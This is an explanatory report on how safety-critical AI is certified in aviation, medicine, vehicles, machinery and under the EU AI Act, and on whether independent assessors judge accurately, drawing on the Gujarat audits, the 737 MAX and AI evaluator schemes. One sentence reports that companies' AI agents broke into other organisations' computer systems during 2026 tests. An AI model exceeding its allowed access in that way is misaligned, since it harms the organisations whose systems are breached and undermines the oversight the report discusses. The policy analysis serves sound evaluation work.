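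Because of these difficulties, EASA will at first accept only models that engineers train in advance on labelled examples, and will accept none in items at level A or B. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposed issue extends the guidance to models that learn by trial and error, to rule-based AI, and to operations with no human present.

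EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. The EU's AI Act leaves aviation largely to its own regulator, which has to write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. EASA proposed general specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that comments on the first closed in March and that the second, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, had not appeared by September. For now, an applicant works from the concept paper and the terms EASA agrees for its project.

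The FAA has worked through cases such as Recommended Cruise Level, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a trial because it only gives advice, which put it at level D. The company submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. The two sides then agreed in writing what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network got no relief from the usual requirements for being a small part of a larger system. (Cofer works for Collins.)

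Manufacturers hope that one standard will satisfy both authorities. A joint committee set up in 2019 by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is drafting such a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to recognise it as a means of compliance. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides on the seventh draft, the first edition covers only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and only levels C and below. It leaves out information security and human factors. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the drafters were then aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

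EASA is concerned that the standard will not be ready in time for EASA's own rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little guidance on evaluating the finished one. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the finished model's precision, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small changes in input, and behaviour outside the operational design domain. Littlewood made a similar complaint about standards for ordinary software. The argument is stronger for trained models, because it is harder to predict their behaviour from records of their development.

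The worst error the hospital's assistant could make would kill one person, so if it were an aircraft system it would be at about level B. Neither the draft standard nor EASA's initial policy would allow machine learning at that level.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a medical device may go on sale. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IDx-DR had no equivalent, so it went through the De Novo procedure for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. In each case the company runs or commissions the studies and the FDA reviews them. The FDA does not require an outside assessor, although a company may hire one, as IDx did to lock its software.

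Some software needs no review. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it only gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them, and if it meets certain other conditions. An assistant that flagged a suspicious order and showed which dose limit the order exceeded might be exempt. The hospital's assistant probably would not be, because it clears and stops orders itself.

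In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. The company should explain where its training and test data came from and how it kept them apart, preferably by testing on data from sites that supplied none of the training data. It should report results with confidence intervals, separately for relevant groups of patients, and say how it will monitor the device in use. FDA guidance is not binding. The agency sets no general limit on the error rate and instead compares benefits with risks for each device.

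The FDA ordinarily requires a new submission for a significant change to a device, a rule poorly suited to a model that its developer retrains every few months. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Final guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

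The developer of the hospital's assistant might plan to retrain it every three months on newly approved drugs, test each version on 3,000 fresh random orders, and release it only if it makes no errors. If each of the 12 versions over three years had an error rate of one in 1,000, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed. A sound plan would therefore require the developer to report the failed versions too.

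The EU has no equivalent of the FDA for most devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules. For all but the lowest-risk products, it first needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products before they are sold. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, one of the middle risk classes. If a wrong decision could kill a patient, the software is in class III, the highest, and the drug-order assistant would probably be in that class. The notified body examines the company's quality system, technical documents and clinical evidence, and returns at least once a year. The manufacturer can supply its own clinical evidence, but for class III this normally has to include a clinical investigation, so a test on 1,000 invented orders would not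 be enough.

### Road vehicles

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before it reaches the road. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is voluntary. Developers who follow it must write a safety case, consider a long list of hazards and pitfalls, and get an assessment from people independent of the development team, who can work for the same company. The standard sets no required test mileage or maximum crash rate. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources for the aviation draft.

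Most other large car markets use type approval, in which an authority approves a model of vehicle before sale. Under UN vehicle regulations, the authority relies on a technical service, a test organisation it has designated. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without needing the driver's attention. The technical service audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and runs or witnesses tests on a track and on the road. The manufacturer's own simulations and test drives also count as evidence.

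Part of the regulation is a formula for when the car has to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. Suppose the car is closing on the other vehicle at v metres per second. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs v/6 seconds to match speeds, and in that time it closes v²/12 metres of the gap. At the original closing speed it would cover that distance in v/12 seconds. With 0.35 seconds added for the system to react, the car must avoid a collision if the time to impact is at least

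v/12 + 0.35 seconds.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the formula gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. In the regulation's model of a skilled human driver, more than a second passes before the brakes come on. The formula lets a technical service give a clear verdict on any single test. But it assumes that the car has detected the other vehicle, and a few track runs can't show how often the car fails to detect it.

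The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles contain one of the few numerical safety targets for a whole system. Manufacturers may use an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation when they introduce a vehicle. To demonstrate that by driving, a fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour. That is nearly three times the distance Waymo had driven by March 2026. Manufacturers therefore have to support the figure with analysis and simulation.

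The UN forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a wider regulation for automated driving, which would come into force in 2027 if approved. It would apply beyond motorways, and its drafters gave more weight to the manufacturer's safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reports from vehicles in service.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Much of the detail on evidence depends on secondary rules. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger services from spring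 2026.

China approves individual models of self-driving car for limited areas. Under a programme that four ministries began in November 2023, the carmaker drafts a plan for testing and safety assessment, the ministries confirm it, and local authorities supervise the tests. A technical institution reviews the plan and the results for the industry ministry. In December 2025 the ministry issued its first two permits for cars that drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over. One model may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

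### Machinery and industry

IEC 61508 is a voluntary standard, though contracts and regulators often call for it. It requires an assessor to judge whether each safety function achieves its safety integrity level (SIL), and the assessor must be more independent of the designers at higher levels.

| Level | Who may assess the safety function |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or an independent department |
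| SIL 3 | An independent department or an independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter choice applies when the designers have little experience of similar systems, or when the design or technology is especially complex or new. A neural network in a safety function would be new to most industrial firms, so a SIL 3 function that depended on one would need to be assessed by an outside organisation, or at least by a part of the company with separate management and resources.

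The assessor would have little guidance, because the 2010 edition has no method for showing that a trained model meets a SIL. Its tables recommend against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and hardly mention AI otherwise. In 2024 the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorted AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no known combination of methods is adequate for the third. The ISO/IEC 22440 series is meant to turn this into requirements, guidance and worked examples. It is still in development, according to a press release from the German testing company TÜV SÜD.

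The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a model that its developer trained once and then froze. If it does, a manufacturer whose robot relies on such a model to stop before it hits someone would need a notified body's assessment, however many tests the manufacturer had run.

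Notified bodies are starting to decide what test evidence they will accept. In a TÜV SÜD press release, the chief executive of QuantPi, a German company, says a notified body for machinery has formally recognised his company's evidence. QuantPi tests AI systems without access to their weights or training data and reports confidence limits. The press release doesn't describe the test cases or any results. The confidence limits would apply to real use only if the tests covered a representative sample of the surroundings in which the machines work, and TÜV SÜD says those surroundings are difficult to model and test in full.

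### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many fields and sets its strictest safety requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, document the system and test it against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Their test data have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Providers may assess their own compliance for some kinds of high-risk system but not others.

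| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and similar systems | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as safety components of electricity and water supply | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
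| Safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of cars, aircraft and trains | The authorities for those products | When their own rules incorporate the Act's requirements |

Under this scheme, a company may assess its own AI for controlling a city's water supply, but generally not its face-recognition system. The legislators reasoned that professional certifiers had experience with products such as machines and medical devices, and that self-assessment was appropriate for the other listed uses, at least at first. This reasoning rests on certifiers' readiness in 2024 and does not imply that a failure in the water supply would do less harm.

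When a notified body is involved, it reviews the technical documents and the provider's quality system and can ask for access to the data. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run its own. It may examine the trained model only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

The two dates come from an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the obligations would have begun. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) attributes the delay to the need for harmonised standards and other support. Harmonised standards are European technical standards formally listed by the Commission, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them. Their draft on quality management reached public consultation in October 2025, but the full set was not ready when the amendment passed.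 Until the standards exist, a provider of a biometric system can't use them to qualify to assess the system alone.

Systems already in service before the new dates come under the obligations only if their design changes significantly. If the drug-order assistant counts as a medical device that needs a notified body, a developer who sells it before August 2028 would not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until the next significant redesign, although the device rules would still apply. Someone will have to decide whether quarterly retraining counts as a significant change. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets can now use simplified documents and proportionate assessment procedures, which were previously available only to smaller firms.

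### Accreditation and designation

Before a certifier can issue certificates under the AI Act, an EU country's authority must designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states. Designation is separate from accreditation, which is a national body's finding that the certifier is competent to do a certain kind of assessment. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it doesn't. The certifier may act as a notified body only after that period.

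The German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for three kinds of biometric system. In its press release, DEKRA describes itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" and urges manufacturers to get certified before August 2026, a deadline that has since moved to December 2027. Accreditation alone does not make DEKRA a notified body, and the company had not announced its designation as one by October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

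BSI, the British Standards Institution, was in a similar position. On 14 October it launched a pilot assessment for high-risk biometric systems, but until an EU country designates BSI, the assessment can only help companies prepare. It also launched two voluntary schemes that day. One measures how well a finished language model application performs with its own data, instructions and filters in place. The other examines how a company manages a product's risks. The hospital's developer could buy either, and the first might produce useful figures if the test orders came from the hospital's own records. Neither would replace a certificate under the device rules.

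Notified bodies for medical devices can already certify a device under the device rules. To assess the same device against the AI Act as well, they will have to show that they meet the Act's requirements on competence and independence.

### The regimes compared

An authority that examines the evidence itself counts as the outside assessor in this table.

| Field and rules | Who decides | Main evidence | Do the developer's own tests count? | Must an outsider take part? | Status in late 2026 |
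|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | EASA | Representative data, independent test data, generalisation limits, coverage of the domain | Yes, under an agreed plan | Yes, EASA | Guidance in use, rules proposed |
| Aviation, US | FAA | Measured properties of the finished model, agreed case by case | Yes, under an agreed plan | Yes, the FAA or its delegates | Case by case |
| Medical devices, US | FDA | Separate test data, results by patient group, change plan if wanted | Yes | Yes, the FDA | Law in force, guidance not binding |
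| Medical devices, EU | Manufacturer, after a notified body's certificate for most software | Clinical evidence, technical documents, quality system | Yes | Yes, above the lowest class | In force |
| Cars, UN rules | National approval authority | Safety analysis, track and road tests | Yes, with an outside audit and tests | Yes, a technical service | Motorway rules in force, wider rules planned for 2027 |
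| Cars, US | Manufacturer, with permits in some states | Federal vehicle standards, UL 4600 if the maker chooses | Yes | Not under federal law | In force |
| Cars, Britain | Transport secretary | Driving at least as safe as careful and competent humans | Details left to later rules | Yes, the government | Full system planned for 2027 |
| Cars, China | Industry ministry and other authorities | Agreed tests and safety assessment | Yes, under supervision | Yes | Limited permits |
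| Industrial safety functions, IEC 61508 | Assessor of the safety function | Evidence for the required SIL | Yes | An organisation separate from the designers at SIL 4, sometimes at SIL 3 | In use, ISO/IEC 22440 in draft |
| Machinery with self-evolving safety components, EU | Manufacturer, after a notified body's assessment | Technical documents and tests | Yes | Yes | Applies from January 2027 |
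| Biometric systems, AI Act | Notified body, or the provider if it follows harmonised standards | Documents, data, quality system | Yes, unless the notified body is dissatisfied | Usually | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed high-risk uses, AI Act | Provider | Documents, data, quality system | Yes | No | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

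## Whether independent assessors give more accurate verdicts

Most of these regimes require an outsider to take part, on the assumption that an outsider will judge a system more accurately than its developer. The best experiment on what makes outside assessors accurate involved factories in western India, not AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying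 about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, which they picked by lottery. The new system worked like this:

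- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings. The researchers call this a back-check.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

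Near the end of the second year, the colleges also ran back-checks at factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. The regression results show the share of readings over the legal limit in each group, as reported by the auditors and by the colleges.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
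| Violations missing from the audits, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors called 84.5% of readings legal when only 55.7% were, so at least 34% of the clean readings were false. A clean reading was therefore weak evidence of compliance, because that minimum was not far below the 44% of all readings that broke the limit. Under the new system, the minimum share of false clean readings was 8%.

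Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at factories that had not hired them, so the new system did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

The factories also seem to have responded, though the evidence is less clear. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Part of the difference in average pollution comes from a few extreme readings at factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

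Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that outside auditors can give verdicts of little use when the factory picks and pays them. It doesn't compare outside auditors with self-assessment, because both groups of factories had third-party auditors. It also can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

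AI evaluation has a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that develop models usually choose and pay their evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

The comparison with Gujarat's pollution audits is weakest on measurement. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke, the law set a limit, and a college could repeat the reading with the same equipment. An honest AI assessor may still miss a fault. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Paying AI assessors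 from a central fund would remove a reason to distort their reports but would not improve the tests.

The hospital's drug-order assistant is closer to a factory than to a general-purpose chatbot, because it does one job and the hospital has records of real orders. A central body could assign an assessor, who would draw 3,000 of those orders at random and have pharmacists mark the assistant's answers. A second team would re-mark a random 20%. That team would have an 89% chance of finding at least one hidden error if the assessor had hidden ten, but only a 20% chance if the assessor had hidden one. Rechecking therefore deters an assessor who habitually hides errors much more than one who does it once.

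### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it had let Boeing employees make many of the decisions on its behalf. Supporters of this arrangement argue that a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than a regulator's staff could, which suggests that the main problem was not a lack of expertise.

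An assessor's verdict depends on access to information about the system. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far its MCAS software could move the aircraft's horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to as much as 2.5. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

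Incentives were also poor. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which about 40% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

The assessment's scope was also too narrow. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation and correct it within seconds, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic. This classification allowed the design to depend on one sensor, although FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA.

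### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company separate from TÜV SÜD, was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never examined its business records or had the implants tested. The French regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

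The court ruled that EU law at the time did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts have disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent. EU rules now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

A chemist with a sample of the gel could have exposed the fraud, much as the engineering colleges exposed false readings in Gujarat. Software can also differ from the approved version if the developer retrains it before installing it at the hospital. The assessor can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved model, which changes if anyone alters any weight, so that the hospital can compare it with the installed copy's.

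| Case | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Sufficient | Sufficient | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Sufficient |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Key FAA engineers did not learn of a late change | Strong at Boeing, weaker at the FAA | People acting for the FAA worked for Boeing | Assumed that pilots would react in time |
| PIP implants | Visits announced in advance | Available but not used on the implants | PIP chose and paid its notified body | Quality system and documents, not the gel |

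### Rerunning the developer's tests

An assessor who only reruns the developer's own test suite may add little, even if honest, well paid and competent. Suppose 100 developers each offer a drug-order assistant, and ten of the assistants have a dangerous fault. If each developer's suite has a 60% chance of exposing such a fault, the suites will on average expose six of the faulty assistants and pass the other four. Those four will pass again if an assessor reruns the same suites. An assessor who wrote new tests with the same 60% chance, and with blind spots unrelated to the developers', would expose two or three of the four.

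A rerun can show that a developer invented its results, left out failures or tested a different version. It can also reveal intermittent failures, if the assistant answers the same order differently from one run to the next. But repeating the hospital developer's 1,000 orders doesn't turn them into 2,000 independent tests, and the developer's staff still chose every order. A back-check in Gujarat was more informative because it measured the factory's actual smoke, which was what the regulator wanted to know.

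Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports the complaint of Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An assessor who reruns the developer's test suite with the developer's answer key solves neither problem. To contribute more, the assessor has to draw its own cases from the hospital's records, have its own pharmacists mark the answers, and ask how many earlier versions failed.

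### Assessment of general-purpose models

Companies that make general-purpose models have begun to promise outside assessment, partly because their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests in 2026. Many of the assessors are small non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

California has passed two laws on assessors. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. In June, the two legislators announced that they were amending the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September and asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies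 that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Desai (2026), whose company sells such assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors.

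Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the companies have not settled who will fund these evaluators, what they may see or whom they will report to. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, embedded evaluators depend on staff who know what they are allowed to tell them, and one of the dismissed employees says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

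BSI sells a test of language-model applications. Biometric Update reports that the test can measure whether answers are correct, factually consistent, relevant to the context or toxic. BSI gives the results to the customer, who can use them to improve the product or persuade buyers.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Access and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the developer, by contract | Usually the developer | Standards and a registry for assessors, with advice on embedding and audits due in November |
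| White House accord | Not settled | The developer | Not settled, and the accord is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Not settled | The developer | A place inside the company, with the level of access not settled |
| BSI's test of language-model applications | The customer | The customer, by buying the test | Tests the finished application, with no power to stop its use |

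In all four, the company that wants a good verdict still chooses the assessor or can do so, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. An evaluator working inside a company could see far more than an auditor on a one-day factory visit. But if the company can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator has a reason to be careful about what she reports.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and that companies give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Giving several groups this access would make it harder for a company to hide a bad verdict by changing assessors, because the other groups would still have access.

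### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a regulated market of assessors in 2023. They argued that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. Governments would set the goals and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find better ways of meeting those goals.

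Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has a similar plan. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that volunteered for certification would receive some protection from liability. A verifier could lose its licence if its clients failed to meet the standards. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says such bodies could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

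*Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* calls the idea "attractively simple yet catastrophically flawed". Scholl compares the verifiers with the credit-rating agencies that assessed bundles of home loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had government approval, but the banks paid them for ratings, and a bank denied the top rating by one agency could go to another. Penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas refusing business would have lost them customers immediately.

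Scholl adds that the buyer of a building wants strict fire rules because the buyer could be hurt in a fire, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm would fall on others. He also notes that Fathom's version omits the power Hadfield and Clark gave private regulators to impose meaningful penalties on their clients. Without it, a verifier's only serious sanction is to drop the client and lose the income.

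A government that licenses verifiers could withdraw a lax one's licence, but that works for common failures, not for rare disasters. Suppose a lax verifier's clients cause one disaster per 100 years of operating a system, and a careful verifier's clients cause a tenth as many. If each verifier has ten clients, the lax one has a 37% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the careful one has a 90% chance. A regulator that waited for disasters would often leave the lax verifier in business for a decade, during which it could undercut the careful one on price.

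Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to make verifiers improve. Gujarat's second year suggests a solution, since auditors there could not compete for clients but could earn 50% more by being accurate. A government could likewise send more work to verifiers whose results hold up when someone else repeats the tests. This requires results that a second team can check, such as marked drug orders, and nobody can yet check in this way a judgement that a model would never help to build a weapon.

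The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the Gujarat system. A federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each one an auditor. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding. Voluntary participation is a weakness because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to join, unless customers or insurers insist on it.

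Paying assessors from a neutral fund doesn't guarantee that they will see what they need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises the question of whether a new American body would have guaranteed access to the most advanced systems or only the access each laboratory allowed. The 737 MAX is a reason to settle this by law, because the FAA's key engineers did not learn of the change to MCAS even though the agency had legal authority over Boeing.

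### Conditions for useful assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to cover too little to have changed employers' behaviour much. The group also advises policymakers that assessment needs experts in fields from mental health to cybersecurity, and that auditors should examine a company's incentives as well as its technology.

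Matt O'Shaughnessy, one of the group's researchers, is wary of legal requirements because a company that seeks an assessment only to comply with the law tends to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views. The law there allowed the regulator to close a factory that filed no audit, and many factories bought the cheapest report they could find. Under the same legal requirement, the audits became much more accurate once someone other than the factories chose, paid and checked the auditors.

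Britain approached the problem by trying to build a market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. It listed uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little innovation as obstacles to growth. The government considered certifying the people who do assessments, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It preferred to start with the people, because technical standards were too immature for the other two. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

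The roadmap is most useful on assessors' access to information. It lists what an assessor may need, including the system's requirements, training data, outputs, algorithm and parameters, and records of how the company monitors and changes it. It acknowledges that companies often withhold such information to protect trade secrets, and suggests secure facilities where an assessor could examine a system without taking a copy.

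The roadmap's four obstacles do not include payment by the client. Certifying people would help if bad verdicts came mainly from ignorance, and in a field this new some probably do. But Gujarat already certified its audit teams and required their members to hold degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. Those auditors reported 15.5% of readings over the limit, while the colleges found 44.3%.
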